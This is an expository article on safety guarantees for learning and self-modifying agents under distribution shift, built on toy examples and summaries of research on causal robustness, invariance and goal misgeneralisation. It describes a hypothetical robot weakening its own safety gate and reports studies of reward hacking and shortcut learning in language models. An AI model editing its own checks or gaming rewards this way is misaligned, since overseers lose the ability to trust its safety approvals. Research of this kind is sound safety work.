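# Safety guarantees for learned causal policies and self-modifying agents under distribution shift

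## What would it mean to guarantee that a changing agent stays safe?

A safety guarantee for an artificial agent is a claim, backed by evidence that other people can check, that the agent will never do a particular harmful thing, or will do it only with a stated small probability. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a self-driving car, or a program that writes and runs code. Engineers usually establish the guarantee for one version of the agent in one range of conditions. But many agents keep learning after release and meet conditions that nobody planned for, and some can edit their own code.

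A small example illustrates most of the ideas. A robot has to cross a frozen pond, represented by a grid of sixteen cells, from a1 to the goal G. The cells marked O are holes.

```
      a   b   c   d
 1    ↓   →   ↓   ←
 2    ↓   O   ↓   O
 3    →   →   ↓   ↓
 4    O   →   →   G
```

The robot's *state* is the cell it stands in. An *action* is a move of one cell up, down, left or right, and for now the robot always lands in the cell it aims for. Its *policy*, shown by the arrows, is the rule that assigns an action to each state. In practice the policy is usually a neural network, and training sets the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. From a1 the arrows lead down the left edge, across the third row and round to the goal in six moves.

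To prove that this robot never steps into a hole, we only need to check the eight cells next to holes: b1, d1, a2, c2, a3, b3, d3 and b4. In these cells, no arrow points into a hole. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calls such cells safety-critical and defines a safe policy as one whose preferred action is safe in every safety-critical cell.

### The three parts of a guarantee

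The result about the robot has three parts: a policy (these arrows), a set of conditions (this map, on ice where moves land as aimed) and a safety property (never enter a hole). Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, uses the same division. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. It returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample if the result is no. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the reason for writing down the environment is to make the assumptions behind the verification explicit.

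The proof no longer applies if any of the three changes. For example, if the hole at b2 freezes over and a new one opens at b3, the robot follows its old arrows and falls in on its third move.

Suppose next that the owner retrains the robot on the new ice. It learns a route through b1 and b2, which is now solid. Then winter restores the old layout, and the retrained robot drops into b2 on its second move. (Anisimov and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with neural networks, and unrestricted retraining did destroy much of the old safety.)

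The owner could also decide that thin ice counts as a hole, while the ice and the original arrows stay the same. If c4 has always been thin, the robot now breaks the rule on its fifth move.

The proof is still correct in all of these cases, but it covers the old arrows on the old ice under the old rule, and the owner now needs a result about something else. The robot may still be safe after its guarantee lapses. If a hole freezes over and no new one opens, the argument about the eight cells still holds. Even so, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the freeing of one cell as a major distribution shift for an agent trained on a single layout. A network that takes the whole map as input may choose differently in every cell once one cell changes.

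An owner wants more from the robot than safety. The robot's *utility* is 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. Its *expected utility* is the average over whatever is left to chance, and its *regret* is the expected utility of the best possible policy in the same conditions minus its own. A robot that pushes against the edge of the grid at a1 forever never falls into a hole, but its regret is 1, the worst possible. The distinction between safety and regret matters because many theorems about adapting to new conditions limit regret but do not cover falling into holes.

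### Proofs, bounds and tests

The check of the eight cells is a proof over every case in a stated set, but often nobody can list the cases. Suppose the ice is slippery to an unknown degree, so that a move sometimes carries the robot sideways. The owner can let it cross 300 times and count the falls. If there are none, she can claim with 95% confidence that the chance of a fall is below about 1% per crossing, because a robot with a 1% chance of falling would survive 300 crossings only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This is a probability bound from samples, and it requires that the crossings be independent and that future crossings resemble them. The weakest kind of evidence is a test result with no bound, as when an engineer puts the robot in a few cells that worry her and watches. She may learn a great deal, but she can't calculate a bound on the chance of a fall, because she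 did not draw her cases from the conditions of use.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) rank verification methods from level 0 to level 10. Ad-hoc and standardised tests are levels 1 and 2. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the special case in which that bound is zero. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, noting that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

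A safety bound derived from testing depends heavily on the test's conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver having to step in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. However, a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, and at 95% confidence the test supports only a rate below three in a million. The conclusion may also stop holding, as they note, if human drivers grow used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

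In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, even a proved guarantee holds only relative to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is in fact safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the robot's six moves and a map with a 1% chance of error at each, that lower bound is about 94%. So a proof based on a poor map can give less assurance than a bound from careful sampling.

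One objection to this approach is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, though the assumptions may still be false.

### Why a sound check turns away safe policies

A check is *sound* if it never accepts anything unsafe, and *complete* if it also accepts everything safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a check that rejects every policy is sound. Designing a sound check that still accepts useful policies is harder.

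If the arrow at d1 pointed down into the hole at d2, a robot that starts at a1 would still cross safely every time, because it never visits d1. The check of the eight cells would still reject this robot, because the check doesn't compute where the robot can go. Leaving out that computation keeps the check simple.

Anisimov and colleagues give a numerical example in which a policy assigns a probability to each action and the robot takes the most likely one. Testing directly whether that action is safe gives only a yes or no, so a training method that needs smooth quantities can't use it. They instead require the total probability of the safe actions to exceed n/(n + 1), where n is the number of safe actions in the state. The average safe action then has a probability above 1/(n + 1), so the most likely safe action does too. All the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(n + 1), so none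 of them can be the most likely, and the check is sound.

The check is far from complete, because it can fail a policy that acts safely. If one safe action has probability 0.25 and four unsafe actions have 0.1875 each, the robot takes the safe action, but the policy fails because 0.25 is below the required 0.5. Below the threshold, a higher score also doesn't mean a safer policy. If two safe actions have probabilities 0.45 and 0.15 and one unsafe action has 0.40, the robot takes a safe action and the score is 0.60. If those probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the score rises to 0.61, but the unsafe action becomes the most likely.

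Caution about the environment has the same effect. Verifiers often keep their answers sound by using a model that allows more behaviour than can occur. Seshia and colleagues warn that in city traffic this produces so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. On the pond, a map that marks every cell beside a hole as a possible hole leaves the robot no way out of a1.

### Causes, interventions and kinds of shift

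A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained or checked and those in which it acts. A *causal model* helps identify which shifts do damage. It is a graph of variables, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and a mechanism that determines how each variable depends on its causes. For example, a robot without a map might judge the ice by its colour.

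```
thickness of ice ───► colour of ice ───► robot's choice
       │                                       │
       └──────────────► outcome ◄──────────────┘
```

Suppose a tenth of the cells are thin, and thin ice is dark while thick ice is white. A robot that steps only on white ice never breaks through. Then snow covers the pond. Snow is an *intervention*, which is a change to a mechanism from outside. It replaces the rule "colour depends on thickness" with "colour is always white" and leaves thickness unchanged. One white cell in ten is now thin, so the old policy is dangerous. A thaw is also an intervention, but on thickness. Half the cells may turn thin, but they also turn dark, so the robot still avoids them. A robot that drilled into the ice and measured its thickness would cope with both snow and thaw. Its policy would be a *causal policy*, because its choices would depend on a cause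 of the outcome instead of a sign of that cause.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) represents distribution shifts as interventions of this kind. Richens and Everitt separate changes to the environment from changes to the objective, such as the owner's new rule about thin ice. They concede that some shifts do not fit naturally, such as new variables that the model lacks and biases in how people select the data.

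The mildest kind of distribution shift is an input shift. In the notation of *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), X is the input, Y is the outcome to predict, and a distribution shift is any change in the joint probability P(X, Y). In an input shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the chance of each outcome given the input, stays the same. For example, if the robot starts at d1 instead of a1, it encounters different cells, but each move from a given cell still leads to the same place. The proof about the eight cells still holds because it covers d1, but a record of a thousand safe crossings from a1 is no evidence about d1.

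A shift in how the environment responds is worse. If the ice turns slippery, a move to the right from a3 may carry the robot down into a4, and the proof fails even though every arrow is unchanged. The moved hole is another example of this kind of shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible changes more finely, into changes in the starting state, how the agent observes, how hardware carries out the policy, how the environment moves from one state to the next, and the reward. Rounding a network's weights to fit a cheaper chip is a hardware change, and is easy to overlook because the policy is nominally the same. No method did best under every kind of change in the benchmarks and small experiments the paper examined, so a claim that an agent is "robust to distribution shift"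 means little unless it specifies the shift.

The agent can also cause a distribution shift itself. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a self-driving car that keeps clear of a tube around a pedestrian's predicted path. With recordings of 99 pedestrians, the designers measure how far each strayed from the prediction and set the tube's width to the 95th-smallest distance. The next pedestrian then stays inside the tube with a probability of at least 95%, provided that she behaves like those in the recordings. But the car uses the new width to plan a new and perhaps bolder route, and pedestrians react to a bolder car, while the recordings show only how they behaved around the old route. Recording again does not by itself solve the problem, because a new width leads to yet another route.

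This is *policy-induced shift*. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls it endogenous distribution shift, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a safety threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next. Wibowo and colleagues reserve the word "shift" for a change in some mechanism, so they would not count an ordinary policy update, because the pedestrians still follow the same rule for reacting to cars. Their usage helps in finding out what broke, but the wider usage is better for guarantees because the 95% came from recordings that are no longer representative, whether or not the pedestrians' rule changed.

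### What an agent may change about itself

So far an owner or designer has done the retraining. An agent performs a *self-modification* when it changes its own policy, code, memory, goals or way of learning, and the resulting agent is its *successor*. How much this complicates a safety guarantee depends on how deep the change is.

An agent that updates its weights keeps the same general design while its behaviour changes, often in small steps. Seshia and colleagues asked that verification either allow for future changes in the learner or run again as the learner changes. A deeper change replaces the policy or its code. The pond robot, for example, might discard its network and install a search program that plans a route from the map. A certificate that specifies a range of permitted weights would no longer apply, because the network is gone. The pond, the rule about holes and the check of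 the eight cells would stay the same, so the owner could still run the check on the new program.

The most fundamental change an agent can make is to the procedure that approves its changes. Suppose the robot must pass the eight-cell check, its *gate*, before any new policy takes effect, and suppose it may also edit the gate. It proposes to check only the cells on its usual route from a1. This seems reasonable, because it saves work and stops the gate from rejecting policies that are safe from a1. But the new gate also approves a policy that walks from d1 into the hole at d2, and this causes no harm until somebody sets the robot down at d1. By then the gate may have approved a hundred more changes using a weaker check than the one the owner decided to trust. To rule this out in advance, the owner needs a result that covers every gate the robot might install. Whether an agent can prove such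 things about its own successors is an old problem in logic.

Suppose someone has shown that one policy satisfies one safety property under one set of conditions. The conditions, the policy and the procedure that approves new policies can all change, and only some changes leave that result valid. The general question is which changes do so, what we must assume about the world and the agent to identify them, and how many useful changes the agent must forgo to keep the guarantee.

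## Does learning cause and effect make a policy robust to new conditions?

Learning cause and effect protects a policy against some changes in its conditions but not others. Suppose a self-driving van has to decide whether to brake before each stretch of road. Half of the stretches contain an obstacle, and every stretch has a warning lamp beside it. In the town where engineers train the van, the lamp is right 95% of the time, so a policy that brakes whenever the lamp is lit is wrong 5% of the time. In the next town, the lamps are right only 50% of the time, so the same policy is wrong half the time. A policy that detects obstacles directly makes no mistakes in either town.

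Then a river floods the training town, and deep water covers one in five of the stretches that have no obstacle. The lamps work as well as before, but a stretch without an obstacle may now be unsafe. The policy that detects obstacles now drives into water on 10% of all stretches.

| Share of wrong decisions | Training town | Faulty lamps | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for the lamp | 5% | 50% | 14% |
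| Brakes for the obstacle | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The policy that brakes for obstacles is causal, like the policy of the robot that drilled into the ice. Faulty lamps did not impair it because they changed only a sign of danger, but the flood changed what makes a road dangerous, and the policy could not respond to that change.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably find the causal policy. Real vans detect obstacles with imperfect cameras. If this van's camera is right 90% of the time, the lamp is the better guide in the training town, so a policy that can use both will follow the lamp whenever they disagree.

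In imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy recordings of an expert, researchers call a mistake of this kind *causal confusion*. In the standard example, the recording shows a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy can match the recording almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is already on. When the policy drives on its own, it never starts to brake, because no human driver is there to brake first and turn the light on.

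### Signs that stay reliable

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to choose the camera over the lamp without knowing beforehand which of them will fail. It covers one-step decisions, in which an agent observes some variables X, chooses an action A and receives a reward R, while other variables U stay hidden. In the paper's medical example, X is what a doctor knows about a patient, A is the dose of the blood thinner warfarin, R is the response, and U stands for unmeasured genetic factors. The *environment* is the continent where the data come from. Environments may differ in how X and U arise, but the mechanism that turns X, U and A into a reward must be the same in all of them, so the method does not cover the flood.

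A set S of observed variables is *invariant* if, under a policy that uses only S, the distribution of the reward given S is the same in every environment:

P(R | X_S) in environment e = P(R | X_S) in environment f, for all e and f.

For the van, the hidden variable is the obstacle. A camera reading implies the same thing about the obstacle in both towns, so the camera is invariant, while the meaning of a lit lamp changes. But the camera reading, like the lamp, is an effect of the obstacle and not a cause of danger. Similarly, in one of the paper's graphs, an observed variable with a hidden cause still belongs to an invariant set because the environment does not act on that variable. Stability protects the policy, and causing the reward is only one way for a variable to be stable.

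A policy that uses an unstable variable can do worse than one that ignores it. In the paper's main example, one action earns an extra U and the other loses U. The agent observes X¹ = γU + noise, where γ is 1 in training and −1 afterwards. If U and the noise are both standard normal and the actions are otherwise equivalent, choosing by the sign of X¹ gains 0.56 on average in training and loses 0.56 on average after the change. A policy that ignores X¹ averages zero from U in both environments.

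The method finds invariant sets by testing every subset S of the observed variables on recorded data. Comparing the environments directly would be misleading because the policy that made the recordings may have used the lamp. The lamp would then influence the recorded actions, which influence the rewards, and even the camera would look unstable. Saengkyongam and colleagues resample the recordings so that they look as if a policy using only S had produced them. Each recorded action gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy braked 80% of the time in some situation and the new one would brake 50% of the time, each recorded braking in that situation gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each failure to brake gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

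The method then fits a single model to the pooled data to predict the reward from S, and checks whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in each environment. It computes the best policy for every subset that passes and keeps the policy with the highest estimated reward. Twenty observed variables have over a million subsets, so for larger problems the paper suggests a greedy search that adds or removes one variable at a time.

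In every environment, including unseen ones, the best invariant policy has an average reward at least as high as that of always taking the same action. Under two assumptions, no policy, invariant or not, has a better worst case. The first is that every hidden variable affects the reward directly. The second is that for each environment there is another with the same distribution of observed variables, in which the unstable variables carry no information about the hidden ones.

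The van example shows why the worst-case claim needs an assumption about how bad the environments can get. In a town where the lamps are right only half the time, they provide no information, and no policy can beat the camera's 10% error. But if the lamps were at least 92% reliable everywhere, following them would have a worst-case error of 8%, and the invariant policy would be the worse choice. The invariant policy protects against large changes, but it makes five more errors per hundred decisions in the training town.

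They also prove that none of this is necessary if the agent observes everything relevant, because pooling the data from all environments and optimising in the ordinary way is then the best approach. This limits the case for causal methods to problems where something important is hidden.

### Restricting a policy with a causal graph

A more direct approach is to learn the causal graph and let it restrict what the policy may do. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Doing*, apply this to faults in a communication network, where one alarm sets off the next. If a graph contains the chain s₁ → s₂ → s₃ and the alarms at s₂ and s₃ are active, the agent should repair s₂, the root cause. They define the causal policy as

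π_G(a | s) = M_s(a) × π(a | s),

where π is an ordinary learned policy and the *mask* M_s is 1 for actions that the graph G marks as relevant in state s and 0 for all others. In the network task the mask keeps the K likeliest root causes among the active alarms. Earlier work on causal imitation learning used similar masks, as Cai and colleagues note, but relied on the exact graph, while their own mask needs only the order of causes.

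The agent learns the graph as it works. Repairing an alarm is an intervention, so it can change only what is downstream of that alarm. The method estimates how each repair changes every other alarm, adds arrows to the graph for those effects, removes redundant arrows, and updates the mask. The policy then continues to learn under the new mask. In a simulated network, this approach reached a good policy faster than standard methods. The researchers built their own simulator because no public benchmark allowed direct interventions on the state.

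Their performance guarantee ties the convergence of the policy to the causal structure, and the definition of the mask shows why the quality of the graph matters so much. If two graphs give masks M and M′, the masked probabilities in state s differ by a total of

Σ_a |M_s(a) − M′_s(a)| × π(a | s),

which is the probability that π assigns to the actions on which the masks disagree. A wrong arrow that changes no mask does no damage. A wrong arrow that masks out the correct repair sets its probability to zero, and no amount of training under that mask can bring it back. A larger K makes this less likely but leaves the policy with more useless actions to try.

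### Robust behaviour reveals a causal model

Richens and Everitt instead start with an agent that already copes with changed conditions and ask what it must have learned.

A *policy oracle* maps each shift in conditions to the policy the agent uses when told of that shift. The shifts are *local interventions*, which replace the value v of a variable with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. For example, a local intervention can fix a variable at one value or add a constant to it. Shifts can also be mixtures that apply one local intervention with probability q and another otherwise. Local interventions can be defined without knowing the causal graph, so the argument does not assume the graph it is meant to recover.

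Two assumptions restrict the task. The agent's decision must affect the utility only directly, not through other variables. The best policy must also depend on the conditions, because if one choice were always best, the agent could make it without knowing anything about its environment.

If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all tasks that meet the assumptions, the examiner can reconstruct an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility. The error in each conditional probability is at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when one variable changes the spread of a second variable but never the second variable's effect on expected utility.

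The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a driver can go fast or slow. Going fast is worth 1 on a dry road and 0 on a slippery one, while going slow is always worth 0.6. The examiner knows these values and wants to find p, the probability that the road is slippery when it rains.

1. The examiner makes it rain, and the driver goes slow. So p is at least 0.4, the point at which both choices are worth the same.
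2. The examiner now makes it rain in every case, but with probability 1 − q also forces the road to be dry. The chance of a slippery road is then qp.
3. As q falls from 1, an optimal driver switches to going fast when qp = 0.4. If the switch comes at q = 0.5, then p = 0.8.

The same procedure without rain might give a probability of 0.1. Since 0.8 and 0.1 differ, rain causes slipperiness. The examiner has learned this only from how fast somebody drives. If the road is slippery 31% of the time with no intervention, it must rain 30% of the time, because 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The general proof works backwards like this from the variables that utility directly depends on to their causes, and then to the causes of those.

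A driver with some regret may switch a little early or late. With δ = 0.04, the switch can come anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, so the examiner's estimate of p lies between 0.73 and 0.89. With a tenth of the regret, the error is about a tenth as large. With δ = 0.4, however, the driver could always go slow, and the examiner would learn nothing.

Regret also hides weak causes. If rain raised the chance of a slippery road only from 0.75 to 0.8, the errors at δ = 0.04 would obscure the difference. The reconstruction leaves out such arrows, so it may miss real causes but never adds false ones. Richens and Everitt used 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables to measure how the errors in the recovered graph and probabilities varied with the regret bound.

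The theorem shows that robust agents have causal knowledge. The paper also proves a version of the converse, that causal knowledge makes an agent robust. Given a causal model whose probabilities are all within a small ε of the truth, one can compute policies whose regret is proportional to ε, even for interventions more general than the local ones. But the computation takes the intervention as an input, so the agent has to be told what changed or work it out. As with the pond robot, a limit on regret also does not guarantee safety.

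The main theorem requires a bound on the agent's regret under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, which nobody could check for a real road. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still learn part of the causal model. That seems likely, but the theorem does not establish how much of it they learn.

### New goals need less knowledge than new conditions

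The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment fits a program that labels images, but not the pond robot, whose every move changes its position. Richens and Everitt thought the assumption mainly simplified the proofs.

A later theorem, which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved, does cover agents whose actions change the state. But it concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. The agent sees the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and faces fixed transition probabilities. It receives goals made of up to n steps, such as "reach the engineer, then raise the alarm", and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Its policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

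√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The examiner offers the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals, and the agent's choice shows which is more likely to succeed. The error is at most 0.105 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, and at most 0.010 for an agent that can handle goals a hundred times as long.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an action has a 1% chance of an accident, the error bound for the same agent with n = 51 is 2.1 percentage points, so a model in which the accident never happens would satisfy it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn low-probability transitions. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check safety, because accidents are usually rare.

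They also prove that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any transition probabilities. In their experiments, a simplified version of the procedure did better than the worst case. It recovered the transitions of a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

Comparing the two theorems, they conclude that adapting to new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If the van's model contains the probability of every combination of lamp and obstacle at the next moment, the van can plan for any goal in the training town. But those probabilities are the same whether obstacles cause lamps to light or lamps cause obstacles to appear. The difference matters only when somebody interferes with the lamps. An agent can therefore perform very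 well on a wide range of tasks and still lack the causal knowledge it needs to adapt to new conditions.

### Planning when nobody knows what changed

The remaining case is agents that both act on their environment and face changes in it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the conclusion of Richens and Everitt to these agents. "Mediation" means that an agent's decisions affect the utility by changing the environment. Their follow-up paper, *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), turns to planning, in particular for an agent that has a causal model but doesn't know which shift has occurred.

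A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of an agent that acts repeatedly and sees only part of the state. The agent keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. In a causal POMDP the state consists of several variables with a causal graph, and a shift σ changes the mechanism of one or more of them. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the agent a joint belief b(s, σ) over states and shifts. After action a and observation o, the new belief in each pair (s′, σ) is proportional to

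P(o | s′) × Σ_s b(s, σ) × P(s′ | s, a; σ).

Suppose the van starts with a 50% probability that the lamps in a new town are faulty (50% reliable) and a 50% probability that they are sound (95% reliable). After each stretch, it receives feedback on whether the lamp was right. One wrong lamp raises the probability that the lamps are faulty from 50% to 91%. Three correct lamps in a row would instead lower it from 50% to 13%. The van can use these updated probabilities as it drives, with no new training.

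The main theorem is that an unknown shift preserves the mathematical form that standard POMDP planners rely on. For a fixed plan, the expected reward is an average over state-shift pairs, weighted by belief, so it is linear in the belief. The value of the best plan is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex. Other ways of representing uncertainty about the dynamics can destroy this form.

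The result is purely theoretical, and planning can still take a lot of computation. With 1,000 states and 20 possible shifts, the agent's belief covers 20,000 state-shift pairs. The agent also needs a list of possible shifts in advance, and if the real shift has a prior probability of zero, no observation will raise it. Even with the right list, the agent may be unable to identify the shift. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads three times in four. This could happen because half of the tails are turned into heads, or because every tail is turned into a head and half of the heads into tails. Both changes give the same probability of heads for a fair coin, but different probabilities if the coin's original bias changes.

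### What breaks these results

Hidden common causes do the most damage when a method assumes there are none, as Cai and colleagues' does. Suppose an unrecorded power failure sets off alarms A and B, and the agent tends to repair A at about the time the power returns. B then clears as well, and the method may wrongly infer that A causes B.

Saengkyongam and colleagues allow for hidden causes, but they need at least one invariant set to exist. If the environment changes a hidden cause of the reward, no such set may exist. For example, when half of the stretches contain an obstacle, the van's camera is right in 90% of its obstacle reports. In a town where only one stretch in twenty has an obstacle, the same camera, with the same error rates, is right in just 32% of them.

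Training environments that are too similar cause a different problem. If the lamps are 95% reliable in every town the engineers visit, the lamp passes the invariance test, and collecting more data from similar towns would not reveal a reason to distrust it. The method therefore assumes that whatever is invariant in the observed environments is invariant everywhere.

Even with varied environments, a statistical test of invariance is prone to a dangerous error, which is accepting sets that are not invariant. The test treats a set as invariant unless there is strong evidence against it, so with little data it passes sets that it should reject. It is therefore not sound in the sense used for the pond robot's check. In simulations by Saengkyongam and colleagues with between 1,000 and 81,000 observations, the test accepted the wrong sets less often as the data grew, and it was more powerful when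 the same number of observations came from more environments.

Data from a single environment may not be enough to determine even the direction of a causal arrow. Richens and Everitt point out that any procedure that trains a robust policy must therefore implicitly solve causal discovery, which is impossible without further assumptions or data from changed conditions. Suppose a van's causal model has the arrow running from lamps to obstacles, when it should run the other way. The model would still predict the training town perfectly, but if vandals smashed every lamp, it would predict clear roads and the van would stop braking. The guarantee that small errors in a causal model lead to small regret does not help here, because a reversed arrow is a large error that the training data cannot reveal.

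Some shifts are not interventions on the modelled variables. If the van's model has no variable for water, no list of possible shifts will include the flood. Selection in the data is harder to notice. Suppose that in the town with faulty lamps, drivers submit a recording only if the lamp was lit or there was an obstacle. Lamp and obstacle are unrelated on these roads, and a third of the recordings show a lit lamp alone, a third an obstacle alone, and a third both. Every recording with an unlit lamp contains an obstacle, compared with half of those with a lit lamp. A van trained on the recordings would learn that an unlit lamp always means an obstacle, although no mechanism on the road has changed.

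## If a policy stays competent under new conditions, does it stay safe?

A policy can stay competent under new conditions and still do harm, because the results on causal learning allow a small amount of regret, and accidents can account for all of it.

Suppose a delivery van's utility is 1 for each trip that hurts nobody and 0 for any other trip, and the best policy never hurts anyone. A policy with a regret of 0.01 can then hurt someone on 1% of trips. At that rate, the chance of at least one harm over 100 independent trips is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring that chance below 1%, regret would have to fall to about 0.0001.

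If a delivery trip is worth 1 and each harm subtracts c, a regret of δ permits harm with probability up to δ/c. For example, if a harm subtracts only 0.1, a regret of 0.01 permits harm on up to 10% of trips. If the utility counts only parcels delivered, c is zero and a regret bound doesn't limit harm.

Raising the harm penalty c reduces harm only if regret does not rise in proportion. With c = 100, a regret of 0.01 permits harm on at most one trip in 10,000. But utility now ranges over 100 units instead of 1, so keeping regret at 0.01 requires a hundred times the precision. A policy whose regret is 1% of the range can still do harm on 1% of trips.

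Even a policy with zero regret can cause harm. Suppose a slow trip never hurts anyone and is worth 0.8, while a fast trip hurts somebody 10% of the time and is worth 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. Fast trips average 0.9, so the best policy drives fast and hurts somebody on 10% of its trips.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that results stated relative to the best policy cannot distinguish beneficial outcomes from harmful ones. They instead compare an agent's performance with the *baseline value*, the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Suppose a town would score 0.9 with a perfect van and scores 0.6 with the actual one. The van's regret is the difference, 0.3, whether it helps a town that would score 0.3 without it or harms one that would score 0.8. To grade the harm, they add an *orthogonal value*, the value of a course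 of events unrelated to human preferences, and measure how far performance drops from the baseline towards it. If a robot knocks over a vase, its performance drops only slightly. Both reference values are averages, however, so a van could beat the baseline by delivering medicine and still run people over at an unacceptable rate.

### Two goals that agree in training

A policy that achieves the intended goal in training may also competently pursue a different goal under new conditions, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to where the coin used to be (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

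Collecting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, so training scores could not show which goal the agent had learned. The agent could still run through levels skillfully after the shift, so this failure differs from ordinary incompetence. It also differs from an agent changing its goals on purpose, because the goal was ambiguous from the start.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models the dangerous shift as a move from a set of levels where few distinguish the two goals to one where most do. If the coin is somewhere other than the end in one training level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so training on the average reward hardly corrects it. Minimax regret training instead minimises the largest regret in any level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one,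 but this cannot help if the coin is at the end of every training level.

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and every reward went to a correct answer. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the model chose A 94% of the time.

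Many of the models could still do the maths. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned its way to the right result and then picked the wrong option in about 66% of its answers, as judged by another language model. The figure was only 19% when measured by searching the reasoning for the correct number, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The habit of choosing A also affected a question about conduct. Given a choice between a harmful option and honest work, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when it was labeled A and in none when it was labeled B. This result comes from a single prompt, and some larger models did not adopt the shortcut at all. Further training on shuffled problems removed the habit in some of the affected models but left others with a strong preference for A.

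Retraining can improve a model on one task while making it worse on a task that is identical except for its label. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that imitated two characters with roughly equal probability. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses the same questions labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label A raised accuracy there from 40% to 63% but cut it to zero on label B, because the training selected Alice. In another version the labels were years, and a model trained on 2025 tasks performed poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks. The researchers built these failures in deliberately, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

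There is some evidence that developers could predict which goal an agent will pick up. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back from fitting, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target. They also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the training history. The mazes are very different from open-ended work, but the results suggest that misgeneralisation follows regular patterns.

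There is less evidence for language-model agents that carry out long tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many actions before anyone detects it. One proposed defence is a reward model that scores each step of an agent's reasoning. Most of the evidence for these models comes from mathematics, where a person can check each step separately. It does not show that they detect an agent whose individual steps are sound but whose objective is wrong.

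### What an observer can predict from behaviour

An agent's training scores may not reveal its goal, but an observer could record much more than scores. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer could predict from a complete record of an agent's inputs, actions and results in training.

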